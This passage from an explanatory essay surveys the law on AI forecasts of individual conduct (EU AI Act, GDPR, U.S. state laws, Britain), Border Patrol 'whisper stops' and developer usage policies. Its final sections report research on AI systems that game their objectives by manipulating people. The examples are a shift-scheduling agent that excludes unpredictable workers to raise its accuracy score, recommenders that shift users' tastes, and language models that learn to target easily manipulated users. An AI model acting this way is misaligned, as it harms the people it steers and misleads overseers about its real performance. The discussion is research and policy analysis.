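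The statistical case for treating these two uses differently applies to the gun example but not to the pretrial one. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 is right about 11% of the time at a base rate of 3%. If 30% of the people caught trying to buy guns will commit the crime, the same flag is right about 63% of the time among them, provided the model works as well within that group as it does across the city. Violence is rare among people awaiting trial, so most flags for it would still be wrong, yet the Commission would allow them.

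The European Commission warns that any added fact must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to exempt a system from the ban. Old convictions are a hard case because they are objective and verifiable but concern a past crime, not the one being forecast. The Commission accepts them, together with a prisoner's conduct, as support for a decision on early release. It is less clear whether police could use old arrests to score people who are not in prison, as Chicago did with its Strategic Subject List.

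In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a wider ban that would also have covered forecasts based on location or past criminal behavior, but both were dropped in negotiations with the member states. The Act's preamble justifies the ban by the principle that people should be judged on what they have actually done. That principle supports allowing a forecast that starts from something the person did, though a pretrial accusation is only a claim that they did it.

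The Commission also sees benefits in crime forecasting for police forces short of resources, and in a footnote it cites OxRec, a tool the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Dutch justice ministry has since told the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it. Investigators found that the tool, which the service used about 44,000 times a year, relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The report also points out that the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, and that the Commission hasn't explained where national security ends and policing begins.

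### High-risk systems

Many forecasts that the Act doesn't ban fall into its high-risk category. This category includes AI that police use to assess the risk of offending, and AI that employers use to recruit, promote or dismiss people, allocate work according to their behavior or traits, or monitor their performance. Tools in these areas that do only minor preparatory work can fall outside the category, unless they profile people.

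Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using one. Overseers need the training and authority to question the system's output, and the European Commission expects them to guard against trusting it too readily. These duties resemble what the middle camp wants but are weaker, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without setting a figure, and a deployer doesn't have to show that decisions improve when people see the forecast.

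The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for employment and law enforcement systems, National Law Review reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to problems with the technical standards that developers need. Systems on the market by the new date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterward, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the new date and avoid substantial changes afterward. Until December 2027, a crime forecast that falls outside the ban because of one objective fact will be subject only to older laws, mainly on data protection and discrimination.

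### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR is the most important of those older laws. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents, but the person can usually still have a human reconsider it.

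Companies could once avoid this rule by dividing the work, with one firm producing the score and another making the decision. The Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. It gave her general information, kept its method secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

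The ruling concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores employees on how likely they are to quit, if managers usually follow the scores. It is unclear how heavily a manager must rely on a score before the ruling applies. In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian branch, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data produced the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the details to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. A separate directive covers police work and allows solely automated decisions only where a law provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention.

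### Loomis and the secret formula

American courts have given defendants weaker rights to an explanation. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge his COMPAS score without knowing how the software weighted his answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the answers and public records behind it. But a defendant who confirms that every answer is right still can't tell whether the formula gives too much weight to one of them. The court also said that using gender made the score more accurate.

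The court required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to include written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial bias. This was a modest remedy, since the warning in Loomis's own report hadn't stopped the judge from using the scores. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts.

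### American rules for employers

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect, after two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), mainly requires them to disclose what they do. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits, but its list doesn't include policing or criminal courts. The law firm Venable expects it to cover tools that support decisions about promotion, discipline and dismissal (*Colorado's New AI Law*, 2026).

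Suppose a Colorado company denies someone a promotion partly because software rates them likely to resign. The company must give notice that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days it must explain the decision and how the tool contributed to it. The employee can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human to review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The employee can't demand a correction to the score, because the law exempts predictions. If a manager instead stops offering the employee interesting work, that may not count as a decision the law covers.

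The law applies only if the tool "materially influences" the decision. In August 2026 the state attorney general proposed two tests for material influence, and the October draft adopted the one that Byte Back considered easier for companies to avoid. A company can avoid the law if its decision makers review enough other information, give the score a much smaller role and have the authority to decide differently. The draft still presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision when someone saw its output and the decision matched it.

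The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently, so the rule penalizes accurate tools. The Dane County bail trial supports part of this argument, because commissioners usually made the recommended decision even when they hadn't seen the recommendation. But the draft lets companies rebut the presumption, and they hold the evidence about how they decided. Without the presumption, employees would have to prove how a manager reached a decision. Privacy and consumer groups, including EPIC, have urged the state to adopt stronger rules.

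California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only to tools that substantially replace human judgment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules don't cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyzes it with other relevant information and can change the decision. Where the rules apply, workers get more protection than in Colorado. With some exceptions, a business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Since October 2025, separate civil rights regulations have confirmed that California's discrimination law covers automated employment tools.

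Illinois has had a simpler rule since January 1, 2026. Employers that use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal must tell their workers. Employers may not use AI in a way that discriminates against protected groups, or use zip codes as a stand-in for those groups. None of the three states forbids forecasts of resignation or misconduct as such.

### Britain

Britain has no ban like the EU's. Police there forecast under their general powers to prevent crime, subject to data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its duty to consider equality by not doing enough to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The same duty applies when a force buys a tool that forecasts who will offend.

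The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of Article 22. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Police have similar permission and can withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision.

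In 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to a crime bill that would have banned police from using AI or profiling to forecast who will offend, but the House of Commons did not adopt it. That August the government announced plans for an AI crime map of England and Wales by 2030. The map would forecast crime by place rather than by person, so a ban like the EU's wouldn't cover it.

### Enforcement

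A company that uses a banned system in the EU risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, and these include police forces, the main users of crime forecasts. So far the clearest penalties have come under older laws. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal, including in a model that rated applications for risk.

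Colorado's law will be hard to enforce. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Workers can't sue under California's privacy regulations either, but workers in Illinois can take a discrimination complaint to the state's human rights agency and then to court.

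### When a human signs off

Most of these laws treat a decision differently if a person makes it, but they define the person's role in different ways.

| Rule | If a human makes the final decision |
|---|---|
| EU ban on crime forecasts | It can still apply, unless the human's assessment already rested on verifiable facts |
| EU high-risk duties | They still apply |
| GDPR, Article 22 | It doesn't apply, unless the human relies heavily on the score |
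| Colorado | The law still applies if the score materially influenced the decision |
| California | The privacy regulations don't apply if the human understands the output, weighs other evidence and can overrule it |
| Illinois | The law still applies |
| Britain | The rules on automated decisions don't apply if the human's part is meaningful |

An exemption for human decisions makes sense if people catch the model's mistakes, but most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A company could also formally satisfy California's test by training a manager who then agrees with every score. Colorado's approach is better because it depends on whether the forecast affected the decision, regardless of who signed it.

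That is difficult to prove after the fact, but employers and agencies could create the evidence in advance. A manager could record a provisional decision and the reasons for it before opening the score, then record the final decision. If the two rarely differed, the company could show that the score had little influence, and a regulator would have grounds to ask why it was collecting scores. If they often differed, the records would show whose treatment the forecast had changed, and the company could check how many of those forecasts were right.

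## When forecasting people becomes a misuse or alignment problem

Having a manager or police officer record a provisional decision before seeing a score works only if they disclose that the score exists, and some officials hide theirs. This secrecy is part of a wider worry about misuse, that governments or employers will use AI forecasts to control people who can't resist. A separate worry concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might start controlling people without anyone wanting it to, because people under control are easier to predict. Rules about who may forecast what can limit misuse, but they do little to stop a system from controlling people when nobody told it to.

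### Border Patrol's traffic stops

The U.S. Border Patrol photographs license plates with cameras, many hidden in roadside equipment such as traffic barrels, and an algorithm flags cars whose trips look suspicious. Tau and Burke (2025) report in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, that agents then tip off local police, who find a traffic offense to justify a stop. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the offense walls off the real reason. Drivers have attracted suspicion by renting a car, using back roads or making a short trip to the border region.

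In 2022 sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight in a hotel and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. They held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In February 2025 police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He was carrying thousands of dollars in cash for a trucking company whose customers often pay that way, and an officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors never charged him, but his employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000.

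It is unclear how often the flags are right. One former agent claimed an 85% success rate at finding contraband, while a former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Suppose one car in 1,000 on a highway carries contraband. For 85% of flags to be right, the system would have to be about 5,700 times as likely to flag a car with contraband as a car without it. This likelihood ratio is between 2 and 6 for the risk tools that courts use. Even for one flag in ten to be right, the ratio would have to be about 110. Evidence that someone is smuggling now can be much stronger than evidence about a future crime, but 85% is still hard to believe without records of the searches that found nothing.

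Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the Associated Press that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and the law govern its use of license plate readers. It gave no operational details, citing national security. According to former officials, the agency has proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing how it uses its hidden readers.

In September 2026 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units also use financial data to choose drivers for local police to stop. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes how a Montana officer stopped Kyle Olson in May, citing an obstructed license plate. A Border Patrol analyst had reviewed Olson's criminal history and "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".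 He was charged with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. The tip may therefore have been right, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many innocent drivers the same method picks out.

CBP described the work as "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. It wouldn't tell 404 Media which financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants, and EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* objects that CBP won't say how it obtained the records. A driver who knows only about the license plate tracking has no reason to ask about financial records.

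### Britain's homicide research

British officials have been more open about their purpose, though they didn't announce their project to forecast who would commit homicide. The Ministry of Justice began it in January 2023, and the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about it in 2025. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that Greater Manchester Police shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people. The ministry expected markers of poor health, such as mental illness, addiction and self-harm, to have "significant predictive power".

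The Ministry of Justice says the work is research. In *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to one of the group's requests, officials wrote that they would not use the assessments "at an individual level" and had no plans to share predictions with police forces. They wanted to learn whether newer methods and local police data would improve on the ministry's existing logistic regression score for serious reoffending.

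Statewatch says that the project's police data covered victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects, but the Ministry of Justice said that it acquired police data only on people with a conviction before 2015 and a full risk assessment. Both could be right, since police may also have recorded a convicted person as a victim or witness.

Homicide is so rare that a forecast would be a poor basis for detaining anyone. Suppose one in 2,000 people in such a group kills somebody within two years. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, several times that of the COMPAS flag, only about 1% of the people flagged would kill somebody in that time. Comparing methods does little harm by itself to the people on the list. The danger is that officials will start using a research score to make decisions, and the project documents do mention "future operationalisation". The ministry expected the work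 to end in December 2024. Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* reported after the disclosure that the project was still in the research phase, under the new name "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment".

### What general AI models change

The British researchers needed years of linked records on convicted people, whereas someone using a general AI model, one that can handle many tasks without special training, needs only a person's messages and a question. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could guess facts such as age, location and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The study did not test forecasts of what people would do, but newer models can answer both kinds of question as easily.

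Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who each write 50 messages a day, averaging 75 words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than 300 people working full time. An AI model that costs $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) could read them for about $50 a day.

The lower cost also removes an incidental safeguard. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment had to collect past cases to build it, and they could use the same cases to check its accuracy. A manager who asks a general model which employees will resign gets an answer without collecting any outcomes, so nobody knows the error rate. The studies of digital twins suggest that such answers would often describe the average employee rather than the individual.

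A government that wants to frighten people might use forecasts even if they are inaccurate. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 young adults would help organize a protest, and a model flags 40% of them and 10% of everyone else. It flags 400 organizers and 9,900 others. A court that detained everyone flagged would be wrong about 96% of them. But a government that sent police to all 10,300 homes might still achieve its aim, because the visits would frighten the other 9,900 too.

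Until recently such a government would have needed many people to read messages, choose targets and go to their homes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that leaders have always needed the cooperation of others to seize or keep power, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence more slowly, without any plot. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labor and soldiers, so a state that can do without them has less reason to serve them.

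Both papers are about what could happen. The actual Border Patrol stops are a reason not to expect too much of human refusal, since Texas deputies traded tips with federal agents in a group chat. But people also exposed the program. Tau and Burke interviewed eight former officials, and Schott's lawyers recovered messages a deputy had deleted. Automating such work would remove potential witnesses as well as people who might refuse.

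### What AI developers allow

Developers can also refuse to allow such uses. Talks between Anthropic and the U.S. military collapsed in early 2026 because, the company said, it couldn't get bans on domestic spying and fully autonomous weapons into the contract. According to The Intercept (2026), President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months, and OpenAI took on a similar contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance" among its red lines. A government can therefore replace a developer that refuses, though the replacement may promise similar limits.

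For most customers, developers' usage policies set the limits. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to such documents. The table compares them with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*.

| | Forecasts of crime | Monitoring and scoring people | Decisions about jobs |
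|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans forecasts "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling" | Bans inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifying people by "social behavior" or "personal traits" | Bans automating them "without human review" |
| Anthropic | Bans "predictive policing" and using its models to "make or suggest decisions" in criminal justice | Bans scoring people's "trustworthiness or social behavior without notification or their consent" | Requires a qualified reviewer and disclosure that AI was used |
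| Google | No separate rule | Bans use that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | Bans harmful automated decisions "without human supervision" |

OpenAI's rule on crime closely follows the EU's ban, down to the word "solely", so adding an old conviction to the file might get around it. But police customers also need OpenAI's approval, and the company prohibits helping anyone evade "oversight, or accountability", which a whisper stop seems designed to do. Anthropic's rule is broader because it covers suggestions, so leaving the final decision to a judge or police officer doesn't satisfy it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* reports that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by an earlier version, which suggests the wording has some effect. However, Anthropic can relax its rules for government customers if it considers the safeguards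 adequate. Anthropic's older *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* page said the ban on domestic surveillance would still apply in those cases.

Employers have more freedom. Suppose a company asks a model to read staff messages and rate each person's chance of resigning. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on classifying people by their social behavior would cover this, but it would also cover many ordinary personnel tasks. Anthropic's policy would probably allow it if employees agreed to the monitoring and were told that AI was involved, and if a qualified person reviewed any resulting decision. But employees who must agree to keep their jobs have little real choice. Neither policy mentions forecasts of union organizing. Anthropic bans inferring trade union membership, but only from biometric data such as faces, and OpenAI has a general ban on interfering with people's human rights.

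These policies bind only the developers' own customers. An agency can instead download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained model, and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't see what the agency is doing.

Guidelines for how models should behave are another safeguard. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that illegitimate grabs for power have needed "many hands" and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and refuse to help. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that OpenAI's models should never help with. Neither document has a specific rule for a manager who asks a model to predict which of 40 employees will resign.

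There seems to be no published test of whether current models refuse to forecast named people's conduct for control decisions. The closest is probably *AIR-Bench 2024*, by Zeng and colleagues, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies, whose 314 categories include predictive policing. But the models it tested are now old, and refusing one blunt request is easier than noticing the purpose behind a long task. A better test would give a model the same staff messages several times and ask it, in separate requests, to identify employees who are likely to join a union, have low morale, or need a "conversation about culture". If the model refused only the first request, an employer could get around the refusal by rewording it.

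### Systems that change the people they predict

The alignment problem can arise without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company has an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own) assign shifts, and grades it on how accurately it forecasts who will turn up. Of 100 workers, 80 behave as forecast 95% of the time. The other 20 do so only 60% of the time, perhaps because they care for sick relatives. The agent's overall accuracy is 88%. It can raise that to 95% by giving those 20 workers no shifts, without getting any better at the forecasting the company wanted.

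Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied incentives like this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a system changes the data it later has to predict. Designers often hope to avoid this by rewarding a system only for its immediate results. To test whether that works, the researchers built a simple game in which an agent could take an extra reward now but get a lower reward next time. An agent that optimized only its immediate reward should always take the extra reward. But when they added an outer training process that periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, some agents learned not to take it, because the process favored agents that set up better conditions for themselves.

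They also simulated a content recommendation service. The same outer process made the service's predictions more accurate but also caused larger changes in the simulated users. Regularly moving each learner to a different group of users reduced the problem, because a learner gained nothing by changing a group it would soon leave.

A harder question is how to judge a system that changes what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalize it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Write θₜ for a person's tastes on day t and aₜ for what the system shows them. A system that tries to satisfy people as they are each day maximizes

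Σ R(aₜ; θₜ)

where R is how much someone with those tastes values what they see. Suppose a reader would rate balanced news 6 out of 10 every day, for a total of 60 over ten days. The reader would rate a feed of conspiracy theories 2 on the first day, but would be drawn in and rate it 9 on each of the other nine, for a total of 83. The system would choose the conspiracy theories. Judged by the reader's original tastes, the same feed scores only 20.

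Judging everything by people's original tastes would avoid this result, but it would also count against a language course that someone hates at first and is later glad to have taken. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious. For forecasts of individual conduct, this means an employee's later acceptance of monitoring isn't good evidence that the monitoring was harmless, since the monitoring may have produced the acceptance.

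How much a firm could change people also depends on how dependent they are on it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define performative power, in a paper of that name, as the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's behavior by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of (1/n) Σ dist(z(u), z_f(u))

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the firm switched to algorithm f, dist measures the difference between them, and n is the number of people. If reordering search results would lead 30 of every 100 users to click something else, the firm's performative power, P, is at least 0.3. The higher P is, the more the firm can steer people instead of learning about them. "Performative Power" shows that competition can reduce this power because users can leave, but defendants can't choose another court and few employees can change jobs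 quickly.

In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured steering in a real product by using a browser extension to rearrange search results at random. They found that the order strongly affected what people clicked. Training on people's approval has also gone wrong in a deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. This shows that the model adapted to please people, but not that it changed what they wanted.

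Evidence of deliberate targeting comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and behave badly only with them. There is no well-documented case of a deployed system that forecasts crime, resignation or misconduct and learned to make people more predictable. Most of these tools are fixed formulas that agencies seldom update, and unlike an agent that both forecasts and acts, they don't choose actions themselves.

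### Four markers of danger

A forecast might have become dangerous if the conduct it predicts is a protected right, if the people it covers cannot contest the result, if nobody is accountable for acting on it, or if the system benefits when people become easier to predict. The table applies these four criteria to five cases.

| | Protected right | Can't contest it | Nobody answerable | Gains from predictability |
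|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizing score used to transfer staff | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
| Border Patrol flags | In part, since most flagged travel is lawful | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| British homicide research | No | Yes, but no decisions yet | No | No |
| Public Safety Assessment at a bail hearing | No | In part | No | No |
| Agent that assigns shifts and forecasts attendance | No | Often | Often | Yes |

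The most useful test for misuse is whether people have a protected right to the conduct being forecast, because better accuracy then makes things worse. The test should apply only to decisions that control people. Employees have a right to resign, for example, but forecasting that they will resign does them no harm if it leads to a raise. The test also misses serious cases, such as detaining people on a forecast that they will kill when such forecasts are right 1% of the time. Nobody has a right to kill, but the detention would still be a grave wrong.

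People often can't contest a forecast, and this isn't always serious. A tax agency doesn't tell people why it chose them for an audit, and publishing the reasons would help cheats. But an audit usually ends with a letter, and the taxpayer can dispute the findings. A driver stopped because of a forecast and held for an hour can't get the hour back, and if the officer's report mentions only the license plate, a court may never hear about the forecast. Secrecy does more harm when the consequences are harder to undo, and agencies could reduce that harm by disclosing the forecast once the case is over.

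The border cases also show that involving a person doesn't guarantee that anyone is answerable. An analyst reviewed Olson's records and a police sergeant decided to stop him, but the analyst could say he had only passed on information, and the sergeant could cite the license plate. Both stages would have satisfied a rule requiring human review. A better rule would name one official who must justify the forecast and the action together, and would require the agency to record searches that found nothing.

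Only the test of whether a system gains when people are more predictable addresses the alignment problem, and the usual court tools all pass it. Applying the test requires checking how the system learns and what it controls. A company could forecast the conduct of a randomly chosen group that the system doesn't control. If forecasts improve for everyone, the system is probably learning about people. If they improve only for the people it controls, it may be making them easier to predict. In the shift example, the 20 workers would keep getting shifts if they were in the group outside the agent's control, and the agent's accuracy for that group would stay at 88%.
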